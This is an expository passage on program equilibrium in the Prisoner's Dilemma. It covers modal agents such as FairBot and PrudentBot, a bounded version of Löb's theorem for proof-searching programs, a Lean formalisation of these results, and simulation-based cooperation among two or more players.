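
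*X*(*Z*) ↔ φ(*Z*(*X*), *Z*(*Y*₁), …, *Z*(*Y*ₙ)).

Here *X*(*Z*) is short for "*X* cooperates with *Z*", and every letter in φ has to be inside a box. So a modal agent can only respond to what is provable about its opponent's behaviour towards itself and towards a fixed list of simpler agents. An agent of rank 0 doesn't consult any third party. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it asks about DefectBot. The requirement that the agents on the list have a lower rank prevents an infinite regress, in which two agents are each defined by how opponents treat the other. (Arbital's *Modal combat* uses "rank" for something else, the greatest number of boxes nested inside one another.)

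When two modal agents meet, their formulas give a pair of equations. For two FairBots these are *a* ↔ □*b* and *b* ↔ □*a*. Substituting one into the other gives *a* ↔ □□*a*, which has the unknown on both sides. Such an equation can have many inequivalent solutions, as *a* ↔ *a* does, or none, as *a* ↔ ¬*a* does. If the unknown on the right-hand side is always inside a box, the fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that some formula without the unknown solves the equation, and that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. For two FairBots the solution is ⊤, so they cooperate.

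Every match between modal agents therefore has exactly one outcome, which meets LaVictoire and colleagues' objection to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's model.

### Working out a match level by level

You can find the solution without any proofs by filling in a table. Give every sentence a value, true or false, at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, according to these rules:

- ⊤ is true and ⊥ is false at every level.
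- "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within each level.
- □S is true at a level if S is true at all lower levels.

Every boxed sentence is true at level 0, because there are no lower levels. At any later level, its value depends only on levels you have already filled in. Each boxed sentence can change value at most once, from true to false, because once the sentence inside the box fails at one level, the boxed sentence is false at every higher level. A match involves only finitely many boxes, so the values eventually stop changing, and the final values determine the agent's actual move.

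*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* suggests an intuitive reading of "provably cooperates" as "has always cooperated before". The levels are then like the rounds of a repeated game. FairBot cooperates in the first round, when its opponent has no record, and keeps cooperating until the opponent defects, after which it never cooperates again.

Level 0 represents an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and at level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 isn't. If all these theories are consistent, no single level describes the real situation, so only the final value counts.

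The table shows the moves of the agent named first, with C for "cooperate" and D for "defect".

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C | cooperate |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D | defect |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C | cooperate |
| **PrudentBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C | cooperate |
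| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D | defect |

Two FairBots both cooperate at level 0. At level 1, each cooperates because the other cooperated at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula becomes □⊥, which is true at level 0. Since ⊥ is false at level 0, □⊥ is false from level 1 on.

PrudentBot's match with FairBot depends on the DefectBot check, □(¬□⊥ → ¬*d*). At level 0 FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, but the implication inside the box is still true because ¬□⊥ is false. From level 1 on, the implication is true because FairBot defects against DefectBot. The check therefore succeeds at every level, and the rest of the match goes like FairBot against FairBot.

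If PrudentBot ran the check in PA, the formula would be □¬*d*. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so the check would fail from level 1 on, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. Two copies of this version would also defect against each other, because PrudentBot too cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. With the extra axiom in PA+1, an opponent's action at level 0 does not affect the check.

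CooperateBot always cooperates, so *p* and *d* are both ⊤, and PrudentBot's formula reduces to □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. Since □⊥ is true only at level 0, □□⊥ is true at level 0, which has no levels below it, and at level 1, which has only level 0 below it. It is false from level 2 on, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3.

The method also gives an answer where van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's model had none. Suppose player 1 wants to match player 2's move and player 2 wants to make the opposite move from player 1. Written as modal agents, player 1 is FairBot, and player 2 cooperates if and only if PA proves that player 1 defects. Both cooperate at level 0. At level 1, FairBot still cooperates but player 2 defects. From level 2 on, both defect.

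Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, also wrote a program that computes the outcome of any match between modal agents, and they used it to check the paper's examples. Duclaux and colleagues report that A. M. Berns's 2026 library *ModalAgents* formalises the modal agents in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Berns's version has no limits on proof length.

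### What modal agents can and can't tell apart

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves, for every opponent, that they make the same move. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. This holds because its formula mentions only the opponent's moves, and replacing a sentence with a provably equivalent one never changes a formula's value. CliqueBot therefore isn't a modal agent, since it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with an extra space.

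They also prove that PrudentBot has to refer to a third party, because no modal agent of rank 0 both achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. For the proof, let *X* be a rank-0 agent with the formula φ(*p*).

1. Against CooperateBot, *p* is true, so *X* cooperates if and only if φ(⊤).
2. Against FairBot, *p* is the sentence "FairBot cooperates with *X*", which is equivalent to □(*X* cooperates with FairBot).
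3. If FairBot cooperates with *X*, PA must prove that *X* cooperates with FairBot. PA can check this proof, so it also proves the boxed sentence in step 2.
4. For PA, *p* is therefore equivalent to ⊤ in this match too. So *X* makes the same move against CooperateBot as against FairBot.

From the point of view of a rank-0 agent, in other words, a FairBot that provably cooperates looks exactly like a CooperateBot.

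The theorem allows a rank-0 agent to defect against CooperateBot. *Yet more modal combat* describes one that defects if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, cooperates if only PA+1 proves this, and defects otherwise. CooperateBot's cooperation is provable in PA, so this agent defects against it. Two copies of the agent defect at level 0 and cooperate from level 1 on. Their cooperation is thus provable in PA+1 but not in PA, which meets each copy's condition for cooperating. The agent is also unexploitable, but it and FairBot defect against each other, as the theorem requires.

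PrudentBot also defects against some agents it could safely cooperate with. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates (□□*p*). Like FairBot, it has rank 0, is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies. But against DefectBot it cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2 onward. PA+1 rules out only level 0, so the agent fails PrudentBot's DefectBot check and both defect. A PrudentBot that ran the check in PA+2 would cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger theory for this check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without any loss of safety, because it would still require a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates.

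### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

The case for PrudentBot over FairBot depends on the claim that it is right to defect against CooperateBot. Many people at first disagree and see FairBot's kindness to a trusting opponent as a virtue. Barasz and colleagues think this reaction comes from imagining the program as a person, and they offer a deliberately silly example.

You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. You would rather stay at home to avoid infecting your friends. But the virus has a "choice" too, because it could mutate and make you so ill that you have to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. You know that cold viruses hardly ever do this. If the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which you cooperate by going out and the virus cooperates by staying mild, then the virus is a CooperateBot. Should you infect your friends to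 repay it for staying mild?

Barasz and colleagues argue that encounters with CooperateBots are everywhere, because the world doesn't come with labels for agents, and almost anything from a virus to a government could count as a CooperateBot in a suitable dilemma. In a LessWrong post about the paper, LaVictoire adds that you wouldn't want your agent to make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

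One objection is that a virus is a poor stand-in for a player in a program game, because someone wrote CooperateBot and gets 0 when you exploit it, whereas nobody minds what happens to a virus. The LessWrong post answers that your payoffs should already reflect any concern for the other side, and if you then prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player, you are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. I find this convincing as far as it goes, but it also makes the virus example unnecessary. If the payoffs include everything you care about and the opponent will cooperate whatever you do, CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend exploiting it, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

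It is harder to tell whether an opponent would cooperate whatever you do. Barasz and colleagues accept that a virus would be worth negotiating with if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. PrudentBot tests only indirectly whether the opponent responds to its behaviour, by checking how the opponent treats DefectBot. That can differ from how the opponent would respond if PrudentBot defected. Suppose a program cooperates with anything whose text is exactly DefectBot's and otherwise behaves like FairBot. It fails the DefectBot check, so PrudentBot defects against it. The program then finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and they earn 1 each. FairBot would have cooperated with the same program and earned 2.

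## Cooperation when proofs must be short

FairBot has to rule out infinitely many proofs before it can defect, so no computer can run it. A program that always halts has to give up at some point:

```
1  for every text of at most k symbols:
2      if the text is a proof that the opponent cooperates with me:
3          cooperate
4  defect
```

This program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its proof budget, *k*, is the length of the longest proof it will search for. DupocBot is unexploitable at every budget because, like FairBot, it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will cooperate. However, a limited budget can prevent it from cooperating. It defects against CooperateBot if *k* is too small for the proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and against any cooperative opponent whose code is too complex to analyse within the budget.

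DupocBot can cooperate with its own copy. Critch reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first, as he had himself. In later talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95% guessed that both programs would run out of budget and defect. That guess is plausible because each DupocBot needs a proof about the other, which seems to require an endless regress of proofs about proofs that could not fit into *k* symbols.

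Löb's theorem resolves the regress for FairBot, but it doesn't limit the length of the proof. Raising the budget may not make the proof fit, because *k* is part of DupocBot's code. A DupocBot with a larger budget is a different program, and the proof that it cooperates with its copy may be longer too. DupocBot and its copy will cooperate only if the length of the proof grows more slowly than the budget.

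### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch showed that programs can still cooperate when proofs must be short, using a bounded version of Löb's theorem that he posted in 2016 and published in 2019. Let □[*n*]S stand for "S has a proof of at most *n* symbols". Let *p*(*k*) be a claim about the number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function.

**If the proof system proves □[*f*(*k*)]*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, then there is a threshold above which it proves *p*(*k*) for all *k*.**

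The theorem has five conditions:

- The system can represent every computable function, as Peano arithmetic can.
- It can write the number *k* in about log *k* symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations inside proofs.
- It can check its own proofs at a limited cost. If a sentence has a proof of *n* symbols, the system can prove this fact in at most *E*(*n*) symbols, for some computable function *E*.
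- The function *f*(*k*) grows faster than *E*(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*.

Critch expects *E* to be roughly linear in realistic systems. The last condition then requires only that *f* grow faster than the logarithm, as *f*(*k*) = *k* does.

The proof follows the original one but counts symbols. Choose a function *g* that grows faster than log *k*, but slowly enough that *E*(*g*(*k*)) stays well below *f*(*k*). Let L(*k*) be the sentence "if L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*)".

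1. Suppose L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols. The system can then prove that it has one, in at most *E*(*g*(*k*)) symbols.
2. L(*k*) is the claim that such a proof implies *p*(*k*). Joining the two proofs gives a proof of *p*(*k*), and for large *k* it has fewer than *f*(*k*) symbols.
3. By assumption, a proof of *p*(*k*) this short makes *p*(*k*) true. So if L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*). This conclusion is L(*k*) itself.
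4. None of this depends on a particular *k*, so the system can prove L(*k*) for all large *k* at once, in a single proof of fixed length.
5. Writing a particular *k* into that proof adds only about log *k* symbols. For large *k* the result has fewer than *g*(*k*) symbols, so L(*k*) has the short proof that it mentions, and *p*(*k*) follows.

Step 5 is why the budget is eventually large enough for the proof. If you raise *k* from a million to a billion, the budget grows a thousandfold, but the binary numeral for *k* only goes from 20 digits to 30.

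For DupocBot, take *f*(*k*) = *k* and let *p*(*k*) be "DupocBot with budget *k* cooperates with its copy". If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes *p*(*k*) true. The system can verify this from the code, so two DupocBots cooperate at every budget above the threshold. The proof uses only the conditional fact that a successful search would lead to cooperation. It never assumes that the search succeeds, so it isn't circular, even though DupocBot cooperates only if its search succeeds. It also contains no regress, because it doesn't trace the search step by step.

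Critch proves that two different programs with different budgets also cooperate once both budgets are large enough. The result requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and to extend its budget by an amount that grows with the length of the opponent's code.

He also sees a challenge to causal decision theory (CDT) here. If two DupocBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither printout can affect the other. On a causal view, one of the programs would therefore do better to print "defect" and earn 3 instead of 2, yet no program can earn 3 against DupocBot. A defender of CDT could reply that the causal influence came earlier, when the opponent read the code that the programmer had submitted.

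### Programs that search for other proofs

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) vary what the program tries to prove. The last column of the table gives the result for large budgets.

| Program | Searches for a proof that | If it finds one | Otherwise | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | the opponent cooperates | cooperate | defect | both cooperate |
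| **CupodBot** | the opponent defects | defect | cooperate | both defect |
| **CIMCIC** | if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | cooperate | defect | both cooperate |
| **DIMCID** | if I cooperate, the opponent defects | defect | cooperate | both defect |

CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent defects. But it can be exploited when its budget is small. With a budget of 10 symbols, CupodBot can't prove even that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and earns 0. With a budget of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. With large budgets, two CupodBots defect against each other, as the unbounded versions do.

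CIMCIC is short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies your cooperation". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other. A short proof that both cooperate would also prove, in a few more lines, that each one's cooperation implies the other's. Both programs would then cooperate, so, by the bounded Löb theorem, they do cooperate. CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate with each other by the same argument. CIMCIC is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's, so the opponent cooperates too.

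These results still hold with some randomness. Suppose a program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. For large budgets, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80% when *q* is 90%.

Critch and colleagues also apply the programs to institutions that can read each other's rules. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they become transparent, each may become confident that the other will defect, and may defect for that reason. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution move from CupodBot-like to DupocBot-like policies before it becomes transparent. This is an analogy rather than a consequence of the theorem, since institutions don't search through formal proofs.

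### Swapping the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but couldn't prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. This symmetry doesn't prove that the two make opposite moves, because the swap leaves the proof system unchanged. If the system encodes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one action may have no counterpart about the other. A proof that the moves are opposite would establish the conjecture, since DupocBot is unexploitable and so can't be the one that cooperates.

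Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem by specifying a system in which every proof has a counterpart. They extend Peano arithmetic with two constants, *c* for cooperation and *d* for defection. They add an axiom that either *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, or *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, and they also include the same axiom with *c* and *d* swapped. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

Swapping *c* and *d* in every line of any proof in this system gives a proof of the swapped sentence with the same number of symbols. The axioms of Peano arithmetic contain neither constant, so they stay the same. The new axiom becomes its swapped version, and each logical step is still valid.

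A sentence normally refers to a program by its Gödel number, which doesn't change when the constants *c* and *d* are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues instead build each program's name from *c*, *d* and a number that the program shares with its mirror image, so swapping the constants turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

The outcome follows in three steps:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Each of these sentences is the swapped version of the other, so with equal budgets both searches succeed or both fail.
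2. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that it cooperates. This is impossible, because the system proves only true sentences.
3. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects by default and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and earns 0.

This holds at every budget, whereas the bounded Löb theorem applies only above some threshold. The unbounded versions of the two programs behave the same way. In the level-by-level method for modal agents, FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 on, while CupodBot does the reverse. But the exact symmetry depends on the chosen system, so the theorem doesn't automatically carry over to a system that represents the actions as 0 and 1.

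### A wrong answer to an easy exercise

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies your defection") defects against CooperateBot, and that with a large enough budget it defects against every program. Critch and colleagues pose the CooperateBot case as an exercise, which they mark as easy, and answer instead that both programs cooperate. Their answer sounds right because CooperateBot never defects.

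The mistake is easy to make because of how logicians use "if". In the proof system, "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" means the same as "I defect or the opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore almost a proof of the sentence DIMCID tries to prove. If there were a short proof that DIMCID defects, it would find the longer proof of that sentence and defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it therefore defects whatever the opponent does. CIMCIC doesn't have this problem because a short proof that it defects would make it cooperate, so there can't be one.

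The result also settles another of Critch and colleagues' open problems by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect when they meet. DIMCID always defects, so DupocBot can't prove that it cooperates and defects too.

### 159,000 lines of Lean

These mistakes are easy to make, so there is a good case for having a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions and main statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean checks every proof regardless of who wrote it, so a sceptical reader needs to examine only the ten definitions the results rest on.

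About 96,000 of those lines establish a single condition of the bounded Löb theorem, the one about how much work it takes to check a proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows linearly with the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a polynomial bound of degree 16 for their system. This is enough because step 1 of the theorem's proof applies the bound only to very short proofs, whose length is at most a power of log *k*.

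The bound doesn't give a practical budget, because (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ stays above *k* until *k* has 33 digits. The true threshold may be far lower, but nobody has calculated it, and Levine lists the budget that two copies need as an open problem.

### Proving that a search has failed

Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's pairing with its own copy. In each of the other nine, a program would have to prove that a search fails, either its opponent's or one of its own.

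Proving that a bounded proof search fails can require a long proof, as a program called AntiBot illustrates. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search can't succeed, because AntiBot would then cooperate after proving that it defects. So AntiBot defects, but no proof of at most *k* symbols shows this. A proof that the search fails would need only a few more symbols to show that AntiBot defects, so it must be about *k* symbols long, or longer.

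The same difficulty affects CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot, that statement is false, so if the proof system proves only true statements, the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot has to prove, within its own budget, that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and it can't use this argument because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system can't prove even its own consistency.

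DupocBot needs a limited form of consistency. Let Con(*n*) be the sentence "no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction". If CupodTrollBot's search found a proof of its false sentence, combining that proof with a short disproof would give a contradiction. Conversely, a contradiction proves anything, so a short proof of one would make the search succeed. Proving that the search fails is therefore nearly the same as proving Con(*n*) for an *n* close to *k*.

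The system can prove Con(*n*) for each particular *n*, since there are only finitely many short proofs to check. Gödel's theorem rules out only a proof that covers every *n* at once. Pudlák, in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), traces the question of how long the separate proofs must be to the logician Harvey Friedman, who showed in 1979 that they need at least *n*^ε symbols for some ε above zero. Later work raised this lower bound to roughly *n*/log² *n* for one kind of proof system. Proofs of polynomial length do exist, and according to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026), they use a partial definition of truth that the system can express.

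Friedman's bound also gives another proof of Gödel's theorem. If the system had a single proof that Con(*n*) holds for all *n*, substituting a particular *n* would add only about log *n* symbols. For large enough *n*, the resulting proof of Con(*n*) would be shorter than the bound allows.

DupocBot needs a proof of about *n* symbols, and the known bounds don't settle whether one exists. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem. If such a proof fits within the budget, DupocBot and CupodTrollBot may both cooperate and get 2 each. If DupocBot finds no proof, it defects and gets 3, so it would do better because its search is limited.

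The problem gets worse if the opponent searches in a stronger theory. FairBots that use different theories can still cooperate, but if a program has to prove in PA that a search in PA+1 failed, the only known method is a brute-force check of exponential length. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) repeats a conjecture that no polynomial method exists. Pudlák notes that proving such a claim for theories of sufficiently different strength would also prove that P ≠ NP, so the question is unlikely to be settled soon.

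### PrudentBot on a budget

The unbounded PrudentBot relies on PA+1 to prove that a search such as FairBot's fails against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded PrudentBot that runs both of its checks in the same system with the same budget *k*. This version correctly defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC or even its own copy depends on the bounded consistency problem. If the proofs of failure don't fit within *k*, both players defect in all three matchups.

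With a much larger budget for the DefectBot check, PrudentBot could probably complete it, because polynomial-length proofs of Con(*n*) exist. It would still need a practical way to find the proof.

### The cost of searching

Critch and colleagues' example code looks for a proof by trying every text in alphabetical order, using Python's 100 printable characters. Checking all 10²⁰ texts of exactly ten characters would take more than 3,000 years at a billion a second, and ten characters are too few to prove even that DefectBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical and determine their programs' moves by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them.

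The bounded Löb theorem applies regardless of the search order, though. If two DupocBots start with the proof that they cooperate, they both find it immediately and stop. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run such a match with existing proof software if the search uses good heuristics. But the right proof depends on how both programs are written, so a ready-made proof works only for opponents the programmer has anticipated.

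A good first guess also doesn't help DupocBot defect, because the program has to use up its search budget before it reaches line 4, unless it also runs a second search that stops as soon as it finds a proof that the opponent defects. The second search doesn't help if there is no short proof of the opponent's move, whether that move is to cooperate or defect.

A tournament organiser can avoid searching for proofs by accepting only modal agents and computing each match with the level-by-level method. Critch and colleagues describe Barasz and Herreshoff's program for this as fast enough for tournaments with dozens of agents. The results for FairBot and PrudentBot would be exact, but they would describe idealised players with unlimited time. For example, two FairBots always cooperate, but two real DupocBots would defect against each other if their budget was too small.

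## Cooperation by simulation and with partial knowledge of the opponent

A program can run the opponent's code instead of proving what the opponent will do. The simplest such program runs the opponent's program with its own code as the input, then copies the resulting move. If you know the other author has submitted it, your best reply is a program that cooperates with it, and you both earn 2. But if both authors submit it, the programs simulate each other forever and neither makes a move.

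### Ending the regress with a coin

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent. The result is ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability that the author chooses:

```
1  with probability ε:
2      cooperate
3  otherwise:
4      run the opponent's program on my code and copy its move
```

When two of these programs play, line 4 starts a chain of runs, each inside the one before. Every run has a chance ε of stopping at line 2, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both programs always cooperate, however small ε is. Counting the first run, the chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01.

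Suppose you switch to a program that defects with probability *d* against ε-grounded FairBot. The opponent copies a simulated run of your program with probability 1 − ε, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, you get 2 points if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 point if you defect. Your expected payoff is therefore

2 × (1 − (1 − ε)*d*) + *d* = 2 − (1 − 2ε)*d*.

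If ε is at most one half, this is never more than 2, so the two programs are in equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so ε can be as high as two thirds.

ε-grounded FairBot resembles Tit for Tat, with line 2 as the first round and line 4 as the later ones. Oesterheld shows how to convert other strategies for repeated two-player games in the same way, by putting the strategy's opening move in line 2 and its reply to the opponent's last move in line 4. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. But the method doesn't work for strategies that need a longer memory. Grim trigger, for example, defects forever after a single defection, so it has to know about every earlier round.

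A program can also avoid the regress by running its opponent against something simpler than itself. Duclaux and colleagues define TitForTatBot, which copies whatever the opponent does against CooperateBot. This takes only one simulation, but it tests how the opponent treats CooperateBot rather than TitForTatBot. Their OBot exploits this by cooperating only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot.

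### Simulation compared with proof

The table compares ε-grounded FairBot with DupocBot, assuming that DupocBot's proof budget is large enough.

| | DupocBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| **What it has to do** | find a proof about the opponent | run the opponent |
| **Work against its own copy** | a search for one proof | 1/ε runs on average |
| **Payoff against DefectBot** | 1 | 1 − ε |
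| **Payoff against CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 |
| **If the opponent runs forever** | defects when the budget runs out | may never move |

The main advantage of simulation is that it works on programs too complicated to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network. Simulation is also much easier to program than a proof search. But ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Halving ε halves this loss but doubles the average number of runs.

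Filan, interviewing Oesterheld in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), objected that these runs are wasteful because two programs go back and forth for a long time without learning anything. Oesterheld suggested that a clever compiler could skip them by recognising that the chain must end in cooperation and that every other step only copies, then returning "cooperate" immediately. Recognising this is a small proof about the two programs, so simulation and proof can overlap. Duclaux and colleagues go further and call a successful simulation a concrete proof of what the opponent does. This is true if the opponent is deterministic, but if it randomises, a single run is only a sample of its behaviour.

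Programs that use the two approaches can also cooperate with each other. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proves this for DupocBot and ε-grounded FairBot, ignoring the limit on proof length:

1. If DupocBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, whether it stops at line 2 or copies.
2. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then DupocBot cooperates.
3. Together, these show that if PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

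CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 1, with CIMCIC in place of DupocBot, is the kind of statement it tries to prove. PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate as long as θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot still defects against all of them.

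### Is CooperateBot what it seems?

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that exploiting CooperateBot may be a mistake if its author is acting strategically. Suppose the author picks a program at random from an endless list. The list begins with CooperateBot, and each later program simulates the opponent playing against the previous program and copies the opponent's move. Your program may then meet CooperateBot either in a real match or in a simulation run by the second program on the list.

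Suppose the author picks CooperateBot with probability ε, and each later program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before. If your program defects against CooperateBot, it gains 1 point with probability ε and loses 2 points with probability ε(1 − ε). Defecting therefore raises its expected score only if ε is above one half, the same limit as for ε-grounded FairBot. However, few entrants would think of such a scheme, and Oesterheld agreed that exploiting CooperateBots is usually better in a real tournament.

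To exploit them safely, a program has to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. A proof-based program can at least search for a proof that "if I defect, the opponent cooperates". A simulation-based program has to run the opponent on actual code, and Filan pointed out that it isn't clear which code would represent "me, but defecting".

### Three or more players

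With three players, the obvious extension of ε-grounded FairBot runs both opponents. Each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, so for small ε the runs multiply faster than they stop. Let *h* be the probability that a run ever finishes. It finishes if it stops immediately or if both of the runs it starts finish, so

*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, *h* is at most ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.1, at least eight runs in nine never finish.

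A program could instead copy one opponent at random. This is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points, provided ε is at most one third. Defecting punishes everybody in this game, so the programs don't have to know who defected first. They do have to know in other games, such as one described by Cooper and colleagues. In that game, players 2 and 3 may cooperate or defect, and player 1 can punish either of them only by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2's program and it defects, player 2 may have defected first or may only be punishing player 3.

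Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. They treat a program's random choices as an input, an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Their program works as follows:

1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, play an opening move without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the same sequence with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to *T*.
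4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game with *T* rounds so far, and play the next move of a chosen strategy.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Then *T* is 2. The program runs every player's program on the sequence that begins 0.35, 0.04, where *T* is 1, and on the sequence that begins 0.04, where *T* is 0. Each simulated copy has a smaller *T* than the program that runs it, so the process always ends. Programs can now use strategies such as grim trigger, because they have a full history instead of a single move.

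The number of runs still grows exponentially with *T*, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite. But most of these runs are duplicates. If the program stores and reuses each result, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the strategy is quick to compute.

### What shared random numbers make possible

If all the programs receive the same random sequence, their simulations agree, and the match works like a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Only the moves in the last round count. A program can't distinguish a simulated round from the real one, so defecting in any round risks punishment in a later round. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. If ε is small enough, an equilibrium can produce any payoffs achievable by a joint lottery over the players' acts, as long as each player gets more than *v*ᵢ, the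 payoff the others can hold that player to.

Programmers have to agree on more here than with ε-grounded FairBot. The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same source of random numbers and the same ε. If they choose different values of ε, their programs still finish, but the match no longer corresponds to a repeated game. The programmers must therefore coordinate before they submit, which brings back a mild form of CliqueBot's problem.

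Without shared random numbers, some outcomes are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
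- If one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, the one with the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by both hiring lawyers. Full cooperation gives each pirate 10, so it is an equilibrium outcome when the programs share random numbers.

Now suppose that each program has its own random numbers. Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability ¾, and bases this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout any one player's simulations. The program of each other pirate then detects the defection with probability at most ¾, independently of the other pirate's program and of what pirate 1 really does. If both respond to a detected defection by hiring a lawyer, they both do so with probability 9/16. Pirate 1 expects

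9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75,

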